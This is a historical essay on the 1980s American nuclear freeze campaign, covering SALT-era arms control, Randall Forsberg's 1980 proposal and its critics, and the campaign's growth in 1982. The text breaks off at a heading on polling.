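# The 1980s Nuclear Freeze Campaign's Challenge to the Arms Control Establishment

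## Arms control before 1980 and the people who practised it

The nuclear freeze campaign was a mass movement in the United States in the early 1980s. Its supporters wanted the American and Soviet governments to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the founding proposal in 1980, convinced that the existing treaties let both sides keep building more dangerous weapons. The House of Representatives passed a heavily amended freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate never passed one, and the two governments never signed a freeze agreement.

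The campaign challenged an approach to arms control that was then about twenty years old. A fairly small group of negotiators, officials, scientists and academics worked out limits on particular weapons, a few at a time, between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both meant to keep their arsenals. Their main results were SALT I in 1972 and SALT II in 1979, both from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Some of these specialists later backed the freeze and others opposed it, and they argued in terms that predated the campaign.

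### The weapons

Strategic nuclear weapons are long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to strike each other's territory. Each country based them in three ways, which specialists call the triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. A silo missile is accurate and arrives in about half an hour, but the enemy knows exactly where it is. A submarine at sea is very hard to find. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, and its crew can turn back.

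A missile carries a warhead, which is the bomb, and is fired from a launcher, such as a silo or submarine tube. When most missiles carried one warhead, the number of missiles was close to the number of warheads. Engineers then developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile send several warheads to separate targets, so counting missiles no longer gave a good estimate of the number of warheads. Much of the later dissatisfaction with SALT goes back to this change.

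Counterforce is the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be used. It requires accurate warheads, and putting several on one missile means fewer missiles are needed, since each can threaten several silos. The worry is that counterforce undermines crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. A government that expects to lose its silos in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire early. Theorists around 1960 drew the counterintuitive conclusion that weapons able to destroy only cities were safer to own than weapons able to hit missiles in their silos, which give both sides a reason to strike first.

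Parity means rough overall equality, even where one side leads in a particular weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* (1977), which over 12,000 scientists and engineers had endorsed by the end of that year, describes such a balance. The Soviet Union had more strategic missiles and more throw-weight (the payload its missiles could lift), while the United States had more warheads and better accuracy. The scientists called this "essential equality" and judged that neither side could disarm the other by surprise. Anyone who cared most about throw-weight, however, could see a Soviet lead in the same inventory.

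National technical means are a state's own monitoring from outside the other's territory, by satellite, radar and seismograph. They largely determined what a treaty could limit. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American satellites already monitored Soviet missile launches, silo construction and submarines leaving and entering port, and seismic sensors could detect underground tests smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. But no satellite could see inside a missile's nose cone. Senator Edmund Muskie explained in a 1969 speech in the Congressional Record that the United States could count Soviet launchers with great accuracy but not the warheads inside one missile, so real arms control would need detailed inspection on the ground once MIRVs were deployed.

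### Arms control and disarmament

Arms control has a more modest aim than disarmament, which reduces arsenals with the goal of abolishing them. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the most widely used account of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). They presented it as a broadening of military strategy. They reasoned that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

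None of those aims requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper of the same year, admits that the level of armament might not fall at all. Krepon's collection shows how far some of the founders took this. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, wanted to determine "not how to eliminate retaliatory forces but how to maintain an equilibrium between them". His precondition was that each side strive for retaliatory forces the other could not destroy, which might well mean buying new ones. Donald Brennan, who edited an influential volume of essays on the subject, proposed that an arms control measure should reduce the hazards of present policy by more than the risk it adds. Someone who applies that test will tend towards caution, because the more a treaty covers, the more depends on its being sound.

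A mutual freeze is a form of arms control by these definitions, since both governments would keep the weapons they had. Some of Forsberg's supporters hoped for eventual abolition, but much of the supporters' disagreement with the specialists was about how much to stop and how soon.

### The specialists

Early members of the field contributed to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They included Brennan, Kissinger and Schelling; Herman Kahn, the theorist of nuclear war-fighting; Edward Teller, a chief designer of the hydrogen bomb; the physicist Bernard Feld; and the lawyer Louis Sohn. Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote the foreword. They agreed on little, but they all believed that the subject called for technical study.

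The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, established in 1961, gave the field a place in government, but it was only one of many bodies involved in setting policy. When its director, Gerard Smith, circulated a study paper for the SALT negotiations, the addressees included the Secretaries of State and Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Director of Central Intelligence and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of these officials had to accept an American position before it was presented to Soviet negotiators. American officials also had different aims for the talks. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department there from 1969. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on those years of his career, describes him as set on limiting the growth of strategic forces, while President Nixon and Kissinger, by then National Security Advisor, wanted an agreement mainly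 to improve relations with Moscow.

The people known in the 1980s as the arms control establishment moved back and forth between government, universities and laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *To What Extent Can the Arms Race Be Frozen?* (1982), the record of a two-day hearing on the freeze, lists several typical careers. Paul Warnke had been an Assistant Secretary of Defense, then director of the arms control agency and chief SALT negotiator. Adrian Fisher had been the agency's deputy director and later dean of Georgetown's law school. Carl Duckett had run science and technology at the CIA for ten years. Richard Garwin was a physicist at IBM who had advised the government on weapons for decades.

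### What SALT I and SALT II limited

The talks opened in November 1969. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents on 26 May 1972, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* recounts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that if neither side could defend its cities, neither would need extra warheads to overcome the other's defences.

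The other document, the five-year Interim Agreement, froze offensive missile launchers at unequal levels. The table's SALT I figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*; the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office gives 744 for the American submarine missiles, probably by mistake. The overall SALT II ceilings come from Article III of the treaty, as reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, and the ceiling for multiple-warhead systems comes from Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

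| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I: ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SALT I: submarine launch tubes | 710 (from 656) | 950 (from 740) |
| SALT I: modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| SALT II: all strategic launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | the same |
| SALT II: systems with multiple warheads | 1,320 | the same |

Either side could add submarine tubes only by dismantling older launchers. Critics of SALT I treated the higher Soviet numbers as an American concession. The OSD Historical Office explains them as compensation, because the United States had more warheads, more accurate missiles and MIRV technology, and the Interim Agreement limited neither MIRVs nor the number of warheads. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the agreement also left out bombers and the American nuclear forces based near Soviet territory, where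 the United States was ahead, and placed only modest limits on strategic missiles.

The Interim Agreement also left both sides free to improve the weapons they had. Article IV, as printed in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, allows the "modernization and replacement" of the missiles and launchers it covers. Within some limits on silo dimensions, a government could replace an old missile carrying one warhead with a new one carrying several, without changing its number of launchers.

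SALT II was meant to replace this stopgap with a long-term treaty that set equal limits for both sides. President Ford and Brezhnev settled the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)* lists its main terms: 2,400 strategic launchers and bombers for each side, 1,320 systems with multiple warheads (MIRVs), no new silos for land-based missiles, and some limits on new types of weapon. The 1,320 ceiling counted missiles rather than warheads, so a missile with ten warheads counted the same as one with three.

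### Why they worked in small steps

The case for going slowly rested partly on the limits of verification. Negotiators counted launchers because national technical means, such as satellites, could detect launchers but not warheads. The case also rested on the differences between the two forces. When one side has heavier missiles and the other has more bombers, limits that look equal require each government to give up different things, so negotiators have to work out the exchange weapon by weapon.

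Arms control also depended on what Moscow would accept. Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 determined to go below the Vladivostok numbers, and spoke of wiping the slate clean. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Brezhnev balked at discarding a package that had been so hard to negotiate, and the talks returned to it. The treaty that Carter signed in June 1979 lowered the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250, a cut of about six per cent. Specialists could reasonably take this as a warning about bold proposals, although Brezhnev was objecting to the reopening of agreed terms and might have received a bold proposal differently at the start of a negotiation.

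In a speech to Congress, excerpted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, Carter defended the modest treaty as indispensable for moving on to much deeper cuts. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, said that a SALT III would seek further reductions and limits on the quality of weapons, but he also promised that the modernisation of American forces "must and will move forward".

That promise was a regular part of the bargain at home, which hawks and doves both recognised even though they disagreed about its merits. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours a strong nuclear force, observes that the Nixon and Carter administrations both presented their agreements as good for American security only if key modernisation programmes went ahead. The institute has an interest in the point, but Muskie, a supporter of arms control, complained about much the same thing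 in 1972. In a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record, he recalled that MIRVs were designed to get through a large missile defence. Because the ABM Treaty had just ruled out such defences, he had hoped that both sides would suspend programmes like MIRV, and he found the new weapons requests bitterly disappointing.

### Earlier proposals to freeze

The idea of halting the arms buildup was older than SALT. The 1985 survey in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* traces it to letters in the mid-1950s between President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin, which raised a cutoff in the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium for bombs). In 1964 the United States formally proposed a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear vehicles, both offensive and defensive. The Soviet government refused, saying that such a freeze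 would lock it into strategic inferiority. The objection was reasonable given the numbers in 1964, because a freeze preserves the existing balance and so gives the side that is behind little reason to sign.

By the end of the decade the Soviet Union was catching up, and the idea came back in the Senate. In 1969 Edward Brooke of Massachusetts, with Muskie and forty other senators, proposed a mutual moratorium on testing and deploying MIRVs. The argument was that each country could watch the other's missile tests from outside, so a test ban would need little additional policing, but only if it came before the tests were finished.

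Senate Resolution 211, which Brooke sponsored with John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, went further. It called on the president to propose that both countries immediately suspend work on all strategic nuclear systems, offensive and defensive, during the SALT negotiations. Sources differ on what "work" covered. The National Academies quote the resolution as suspending further "development", while the Federation of American Scientists record has "deployment", which is much narrower because it would allow laboratory work to continue. According to the Congressional Record (1970), Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, described the resolution to the Senate on 9 April 1970 as a freeze on the deployment and testing of new systems, and stressed the word "mutually". His description fits "deployment" better.

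The resolution passed that month by 72 votes to 6. The Foreign Relations Committee had argued in its report that deployments, once begun, take years to complete and provoke further weapons in reply, which complicate the negotiation. It called the chance of an interim halt "fleeting". The vote did not bind Nixon, and the agreement he signed two years later left MIRVs unrestricted. At the 1982 hearing, which he chaired, Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations read the committee's words aloud and asked whether American security would have been better or worse if the government had taken the Senate's advice.

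### The position in 1980

The United States did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, so the treaty never came into force. Carter, and later Ronald Reagan, promised to comply with it as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. This arrangement lasted until the United States repudiated it in 1986. So at the start of the 1980s, the specialists' main achievement of the previous seven years was a signed treaty that depended on the two governments' promises.

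Some scientists had lost patience well before that. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists credited SALT with limiting missile defences, barring each side from interfering with the other's monitoring, and keeping the two sides talking. But it noted that the ceilings on missiles were very high, the stockpiles had not shrunk, and competition to improve weapons was almost unlimited. It expected that year's total of roughly 12,000 strategic warheads to reach 30,000 long before the end of the century.

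They also made a stronger charge, that SALT I had made things worse. By capping launchers, they argued, it had stimulated a race for accuracy, more powerful missiles and more warheads on each launcher. The ceilings cannot have started that race, because Brooke and Muskie were trying to stop MIRV tests three years before any ceiling existed, and the United States had begun to deploy MIRVs by 1972. But the ceilings did leave it as the obvious way to keep competing.

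Under the declaration's proposal, the United States would announce an end to underground nuclear tests, provided that the Soviet Union followed within a reasonable time. It would also not field-test or deploy new strategic weapons for two or three years if the Soviet Union demonstrably did the same. The proposal did not cover the production of warheads and missiles.

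## Randall Forsberg's proposal for a complete halt, 1979–1981

Randall Forsberg, an American married to a Swede, came to arms control through a temporary typing job in 1968, while living in Stockholm. She worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the Swedish government had just founded. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987), she recalls being surprised by what she typed. She found that everything one needed to know about nuclear forces was in the published literature, and she saw no serious effort in the arms control talks to reverse the build-up. She decided to stay out of government, learn as much as officials knew, and teach it to activists, teachers and journalists.

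Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, recounts how Forsberg learned that test ban talks in 1963 had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. She wondered why they had not compromised on five. She later took a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in 1980 she founded the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies near Boston. She had trained in arms control but had never held a government job in the field.

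### Asking both governments to stop

The American peace movement was small in 1979, and SALT II had split it. Sidney Lens, a veteran activist who took part in the quarrel, recounts it in *How Deep a Freeze?* (1982). Some groups opposed the treaty because it would let each superpower add about 4,000 warheads. Most supported it with misgivings, fearing a larger build-up without it. Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed an amendment that would have added a freeze on new nuclear weapons to the treaty. Most peace groups welcomed the amendment at first but dropped it for fear of endangering ratification. When the treaty stalled anyway, they no longer had that reason not to back a freeze.

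Several of the larger groups already had their own demand, that the United States stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), the historian Lawrence Wittner identifies these groups as Mobilization for Survival, a major anti-nuclear organisation, and three religious groups that backed it: the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC, a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation.

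Forsberg had been speaking to such groups since 1975. In mid-1979 she suggested that they unite behind a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. She also travelled to the Soviet Union that year with an AFSC delegation exploring whether a moratorium was feasible. By December, when she addressed Mobilization for Survival's annual meeting, she had dropped the call to end intervention and kept the freeze.

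Forsberg had ten minutes to address an audience of about 600. In 1987 she recalled telling them that the public was confused by a movement whose demands ranged from cancelling one weapon to total disarmament. She argued that neither small nor utopian demands moved people to act, and that unilateral ones put them off. A single, moderate demand that also bound the Soviet Union could draw in people who had never been activists. She also thought that talk of nuclear war on its own left people in despair, and that they needed a concrete step to work for. By her account to Wittner, she told the groups that if they made their moratorium bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

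Both accounts of the speech are Forsberg's own, given eight and twenty years later, after the campaign had proved her largely right about public opinion. In polls over the following years, 70 per cent or more supported a bilateral freeze. But Macmillan cites a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 per cent were in favour, and the numbers roughly reversed when the question supposed that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. So the majority she expected existed, but it depended on people believing that the two sides were about equal.

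### What the freeze would stop

Forsberg began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in late December 1979. In an account published by AFSC, one of its New England organisers describes her as the principal author and traces the idea to discussions in the Boston Study Group, an MIT-based circle that included Philip and Phyllis Morrison, veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project. Forsberg's institute and the three religious groups published the Call in April 1980.

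Forsberg's four-page proposal called on the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) reprints this core passage in order to attack it. The freeze would also cover missiles and new aircraft "designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons". Forsberg warned that the two countries had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, could destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour, and planned to build 20,000 more warheads. She also listed domestic uses for the money a freeze would save, and later steps such as cutting the arsenals and bringing in other countries.

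Forsberg set out most of the detailed rules in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, published in *Scientific American* in November 1982. According to the National Academies survey, nobody ever issued an authoritative text of the proposal, and state and local versions differed. The table follows Forsberg's version, as the survey summarises it and as she explained it to specialists in September 1982.

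| Item | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons | Enriched uranium for naval reactors |
| Warheads | Test explosions, manufacture of the nuclear parts, final assembly | Upkeep of existing warheads |
| Missiles | Testing, production and deployment of all missiles designed for nuclear warheads | Upkeep of existing missiles |
| Aircraft | New types, and extra aircraft of old types, designed primarily for nuclear delivery | Upkeep of existing aircraft |
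| Submarines | Boats carrying new kinds of missile | One-for-one replacement, with existing missiles only |
| Non-nuclear defences | Nothing beyond the ABM Treaty's limits | Everything that treaty allows |

The right-hand column exists because weapons age. Forsberg reasoned that if all work stopped at once, the existing forces would become less reliable after some years, before the two governments had agreed what to cut. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that helps start the fusion reaction in a thermonuclear weapon, posed a particular problem because it decays, and technicians must replace the tritium components every few years. She would therefore have let each side keep its tritium assembly plants open and run perhaps one military reactor to supply them. Bombers and missiles would also need spare parts. Submarines last about 30 years, so some would wear out during even a short freeze,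 and she had exempted their replacement from the start.

The rule on replacement is less clear than the rest. According to the National Academies, existing systems could be maintained and replaced until the two sides agreed to remove them, yet the freeze also banned the production of all nuclear missiles. These two rules are consistent only if "replacement" mostly means replacing parts, which is how the passages on bombers and missiles read. Forsberg plainly ruled out modernisation, which SALT I had allowed.

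Forsberg had the most trouble with dual-capable systems, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and she offered a choice of rules. Governments could build new systems equipped only for conventional weapons, or they could build new dual-capable ones only to replace old ones. If inspectors could not check either rule, the freeze would leave such systems out and rely on the halt in warhead production. This last option is weaker than it looks, but it would still limit nuclear forces, because a country that built a hundred extra fighter-bombers could arm them only with nuclear warheads it already had.

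### Why a complete halt

Forsberg stressed in the Call that a freeze would preserve the rough parity between American and Soviet nuclear forces, so neither government would lose by stopping. The forces had not been roughly equal when Moscow refused the American proposal of 1964, but many specialists accepted that they now were. The Union of Concerned Scientists had concluded from this parity in 1977 that the superpowers could still act to stop the arms race. The Reagan administration and the Heritage Foundation held that the Soviet Union was ahead. If they were right, much of the case for freezing first would fail, which is why so much of the later debate was about counting weapons.

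Forsberg then argued that parity would not last, because the next weapons were counterforce weapons. They would reward a first strike and press the other side to fire as soon as its radars reported an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. In the Call she wrote that the new programmes would "pull the nuclear tripwire tighter", and the *Scientific American* article treats mistaken launches on warning as one of the main risks a freeze would reduce.

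This was close to orthodox doctrine among arms control specialists. At the Federation of American Scientists hearing in 1982, Richard Garwin, who thought a comprehensive freeze was not ready to be negotiated, agreed that any reasonable freeze would ease the pressure to launch under attack. In *Physics Today* in 1983, the Princeton researchers Feiveson and von Hippel observed that although a freeze would cover many kinds of weapon, President Reagan had counterforce systems in mind when he rejected it. He wanted to build these systems, which Forsberg wanted to prevent more than any others.

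Forsberg disagreed with the specialists over method. She thought that a treaty limiting only some weapons shifts the competition to the others. After the 1963 test ban ended explosions in the atmosphere, both countries kept developing new warheads through underground tests. In her view, the negotiators had fitted SALT II's ceilings "like a glove" around the weapons each side already planned to build. The Union of Concerned Scientists had made a similar complaint about SALT I.

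The history partly supports this, since both governments built weapons that their treaties still allowed. It is harder to show that they built more than they would have without a treaty, and the 1963 test ban stopped most of the fallout that had alarmed parents. But Forsberg did not need the stronger claim. If counterforce weapons are the main danger and partial limits merely fail to stop them, then partial limits are the wrong tool.

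From this she concluded that a total halt would be simpler and safer than another set of ceilings. She argued that it would also be easier to police, since any operating missile plant would be a violation. It is harder to say whether this holds for warheads. In September 1982 the Federation of American Scientists explained that under the freeze approach, negotiators would presume that testing, production and deployment should stop. They would let an activity continue only if they saw no way to stop it or if including it would hopelessly complicate the agreement. Under SALT, by contrast, a weapon was allowed unless the two sides had agreed to limit it.

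Forsberg's argument about exceptions also applies to her own proposal. She exempted submarines, tritium, conventional aircraft and non-nuclear defences, so by her reasoning the arms race should move into those areas. Her rules partly answer this objection, because one-for-one replacement with existing missiles preserves an old capability without adding a new one. At the hearing, she also argued that the freeze was meant to last five or ten years while the two sides negotiated reductions, and that refusing it because some weapons might be "upgraded slightly" would sacrifice its main benefits over a minor flaw. This is a sensible answer, but a SALT negotiator would have defended a treaty with gaps in the same way.

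Forsberg put reductions last in her sequence because, if the two governments cut first and went on modernising, they could retire old warheads while deploying more dangerous new ones. In 1987 she complained that Reagan had presented the freeze as a plan to keep the current numbers, when its purpose was to stop new types of weapons and then make cuts. The Heritage Foundation replied that the Soviet Union would never trade away a lead once a freeze had secured it, an objection that also assumes there was a Soviet lead.

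### Simplicity as a strategy

Forsberg knew the technical literature well enough to write a complicated proposal, and in 1982 she more or less did. She kept the Call short so that people outside the field could judge it. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982).

Critics of nuclear policy had to learn its technical vocabulary before anyone would listen to them. Lens admits that in the mid-1970s antiwar activists did not know terms such as "counterforce" and "damage limitation" and could not challenge the Pentagon on facts. Macmillan describes a circle of defence intellectuals who thought nuclear policy should belong to those who had mastered its details, and some ordinary citizens agreed. When freeze resolutions reached New England town meetings in March 1981, one New Hampshire opponent protested,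 "There's no place in town meeting for politics!" But voters could have an opinion on whether both countries should stop building missiles without knowing how to compare their throw-weight.

The Heritage Foundation also named simplicity as one of the freeze's key selling points, but meant it as a criticism, arguing that the drafters had dismissed the complexities of arms control. The criticism had some merit. Voters who approved the principle of a halt had not approved a tritium reactor or chosen among three rules for fighter-bombers, and specialists would have had to settle those matters. But the principle was still a real choice, because under SALT officials had decided for the public that new weapons would keep coming.

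Some senior insiders endorsed the Call. Macmillan's list of endorsers includes the former defence secretary Clark Clifford, the former CIA director William Colby and the diplomat George Kennan, along with Jerome Wiesner and Bernard Feld, who had both contributed to the 1960 *Daedalus* issue. By May 1981, the Federation of American Scientists' *Four Approaches to the Arms Race* (1981) listed, among the forces that kept the arms race going, disillusionment about whether meaningful arms control was feasible.

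### The plan and the first vote

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa, another member of the Boston Study Group, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace organisations, then seek the backing of major interest groups, then educate "Middle America", and only then take the issue into elections. Until then, it would stay away from Washington. Forsberg wanted local supporters, once they were strong enough, to approach their own members of Congress so that pressure would, in her word, "percolate" upwards.

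The organisers began by asking 40 or 50 national peace groups to reprint the Call or post it to their local chapters. Readers were to take it to town councils, school boards, garden clubs and anywhere else that might endorse it. Forsberg estimated that several hundred thousand copies went out between April and December 1980, but the national press ignored them.

To the dismay of the movement's leaders, Wittner writes, activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze resolution on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts, four years before the electoral stage that was to come last in the plan. A defeat could have ended the proposal's chances. Frances Crowe of the AFSC and Randy Kehler, who had experience with referendums against nuclear power plants, ran a campaign of house meetings, film showings and school talks. The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, by about three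 to two overall.

Ronald Reagan won the presidency on the same day, and by the AFSC organiser's account the freeze carried even the districts that voted for him. Kehler took this as proof that the issue crossed party lines. Three districts in one part of Massachusetts cannot prove that for the country, but they did show that a voter could want both a tougher president and an end to the arms race. Forsberg saw no contradiction, because she thought people voted for Reagan out of national pride and for the freeze because that pride did not require an arms race. The campaign already had a text, a plan and a victory at the polls before Reagan took office, although his administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war later helped it to grow.

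In March 1981 the movement held its first national conference, at Georgetown University in Washington. Macmillan reports that delegates disagreed about the purpose of the freeze. Some saw it as a goal in itself, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable battle that could lead to a wider challenge to militarism and changed relations with Moscow. Some supporters wanted the campaign to make that wider case openly, for instance by linking the arms race to American interventions in the Third World. The conference decided to keep to the freeze and build support slowly. Despite her longer-term aims, Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

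The same thinking decided where the campaign would have its office. East Coast peace groups offered to house it, and the organisers turned them down and went to St. Louis, Missouri, in the middle of the country, where it would look less like a project of the usual activists. Kehler became national coordinator. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, so he was hardly a typical Midwesterner, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut, articulate and keen to keep the campaign in the mainstream. (By 1982 this approach had brought the freeze onto ballots across the country.)

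### The objection from the left

Radicals thought the organisers had conceded too much. *The Nuclear Freeze* (1982), published in the Detroit anarchist paper *Fifth Estate*, explained why its writers had refused to sign the petition. A freeze would leave every deployed weapon in place, which by Lens's count meant some 30,000 American warheads and 20,000 Soviet ones. Both Lens and the article held that a freeze would barely reduce the risk of nuclear war. The article added that it would not affect the American global interests for which, in the writers' view, Washington had repeatedly threatened to use the bomb.

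They also found gaps in the proposal's coverage. Stealth bombers and cruise missiles might escape the freeze because they could carry conventional weapons, and work on anti-submarine warfare and missile defence could continue, though both would help a country that planned to strike first. The objection about bombers is debatable, since the freeze would ban an aircraft designed primarily for nuclear delivery whatever else it could carry. The objection about anti-submarine warfare and missile defence is stronger, because Forsberg herself feared a first strike and her rules left most of that work unrestricted.

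Seymour Melman, co-chairman of the disarmament group SANE and a critical supporter of the freeze, used Forsberg's reasoning about partial limits against her. He expected the Pentagon to accept a halt in warheads only in return for a huge increase in everything else. He believed President Kennedy had secured the 1963 test ban in this way, by expanding every other kind of armament.

*Fifth Estate* returned to the subject after the *Scientific American* article came out. *The Freeze–Too Little, Too Late* (1983) called the provisions for tritium, spare parts and submarines loopholes. Its writers thought the article was written for military planners, and that Forsberg was a professional arms control expert who might one day negotiate for a Democratic president. In their view, experts had always controlled the freeze. Citizens would "urge" a government to "propose" something, and the usual people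 would then negotiate it in private.

The organisers answered that the freeze was a first step that would teach people about the arms race while they worked for something they could win. Most Americans, they argued, were not ready for a more radical demand. In a phrase Macmillan quotes, the freeze was "small enough to be achievable, and large enough to be inspiring". AFSC's New England staff had gone through the same doubts in what their organiser remembers as a soul-searching meeting, and decided to back the Call knowing that it did not ask for abolition.

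Lens accepted that answer on the condition that the campaign openly declare abolition its real goal. He noted that the petition used across most of the country called the freeze a step towards reducing the arsenals but proposed no further steps. *Fifth Estate* rejected the answer entirely, arguing that activists who open with a compromise give up what they could have left politicians to bargain away later. This is sound advice on bargaining, but the peace movement of 1980 had very little to bargain with. Forsberg's immediate problem was recruitment, and the unilateral moratorium that the groups had been promoting before her speech had not solved it.

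## The mass campaign and the White House effort against it, 1982

Few people outside the peace movement had heard of the freeze campaign when it held its first national conference in March 1981. Fifteen months later it drew about half a million people, and perhaps twice that, to a rally in New York. The proposal had hardly changed, so the campaign grew mostly because of what governments had been doing and saying.

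### Why the idea spread when it did

Relations between Washington and Moscow had been worsening since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Maar's history *A Force to be Reckoned With* describes the American nuclear policies that followed. In 1980 President Carter issued Presidential Directive 59, which made limited nuclear war part of official planning. He also began to push for the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. Reagan pursued the MX along with the B-1 bomber and the Trident II submarine missile. In August 1981 he announced production of the neutron bomb, an enhanced-radiation battlefield weapon that Carter had turned down. Reagan's first budget would have raised defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986 while cutting 83 social programmes, according to Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011).

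The build-up began before Reagan, but he enlarged it, and he and his officials talked about nuclear war in ways that frightened people. At his first press conference he said that Soviet leaders claimed the right "to commit any crime, to lie, to cheat". In October 1981 he publicly discussed the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe. White House aides admitted to Time in March 1982 that indiscreet statements by the president and his staff might have added to public anxiety. One adviser thought the anxiety was a consequence of the policy itself, since an administration that warns of Soviet nuclear superiority makes people face the danger they are in. On this view, warnings meant to win support for new weapons also increased support for the freeze.

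Meanwhile, the Senate had shelved SALT II, and by March 1982 no new strategic arms talks had begun. Kemper argues in *More Than a FREEZE* that people were losing confidence in the government's ability to cope with nuclear weapons, and that "freeze" was a simple word under which very different groups could unite.

Organisations with other purposes did much to alarm the public about nuclear war. Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members lectured on what a 20-megaton bomb would do to a city, grew from ten doctors in 1979 to 11,000 by early 1982. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which ran in The New Yorker that winter, described the effects of a nuclear war in harrowing detail. Roger Molander, a former nuclear strategist at the National Security Council, organised Ground Zero Week from 18 to 25 April 1982, with talks, films and vigils in 650 communities. The doctors backed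 the freeze, but Molander's group took no position on any proposal. By 1982 many people were afraid, and Forsberg's proposal, which was already in print, gave them a specific goal to work for.

Peterson also gives the recession a good deal of weight. Unemployment rose from 7.2 per cent in December 1980 to 10.8 per cent two years later, and voters could see money going to missiles that might have gone to them. The recession probably explains resentment of the defence budget better than it explains fear of war. The organisers of the New York rally appealed to both with the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs".

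### Counting the support

The campaign's strategy was to collect local votes, so they were the easiest measure of its strength. *Time* put the number of volunteers at 20,000 in March 1982, and by midyear the movement was established in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts.

| When | Who voted or endorsed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favour | Wittner |
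| To March 1982 | New England town meetings, city councils, state legislatures | 257, 31 and 6 in favour | Time |
| September 1982 | Wisconsin | Passed | Wittner |
| 2 November 1982 | Nine other states | Eight passed | Wittner |
| Autumn 1982 | District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties | All but three passed | Wittner |
| To November 1983 | City councils, county councils, state legislatures (one or both houses) | Over 370, 71 and 23 in favour | Wittner |

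In the autumn referendums, the freeze won in eight of the nine states that voted on election day. Some accounts say nine of ten because they include Wisconsin, which voted two months earlier. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the question, which by Wittner's account made it the largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history.

The measures voters approved varied somewhat by state, as texts quoted by the Heritage Foundation show. Californians authorised their governor to write to the president, urging him to propose an immediate halt "that can be checked and verified by both sides". Michigan's measure asked Congress to move the savings from a freeze to civilian use, and New Jersey's called for spending them on human needs and tax reduction. None of these votes bound the federal government.

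The New York rally on 12 June was free and outdoors, so its attendance can only be estimated. Wittner puts it at nearly a million, while a senior FBI official told Congress the following month that about 500,000 people had taken part. Forsberg told the crowd that the campaign had mobilised the biggest peacetime peace movement in American history. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

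Organisations that had never taken a position on defence joined the campaign, including the American Nurses Association and the National Education Association. Most of the large churches also joined, which worried the White House more.

### What the polls measured

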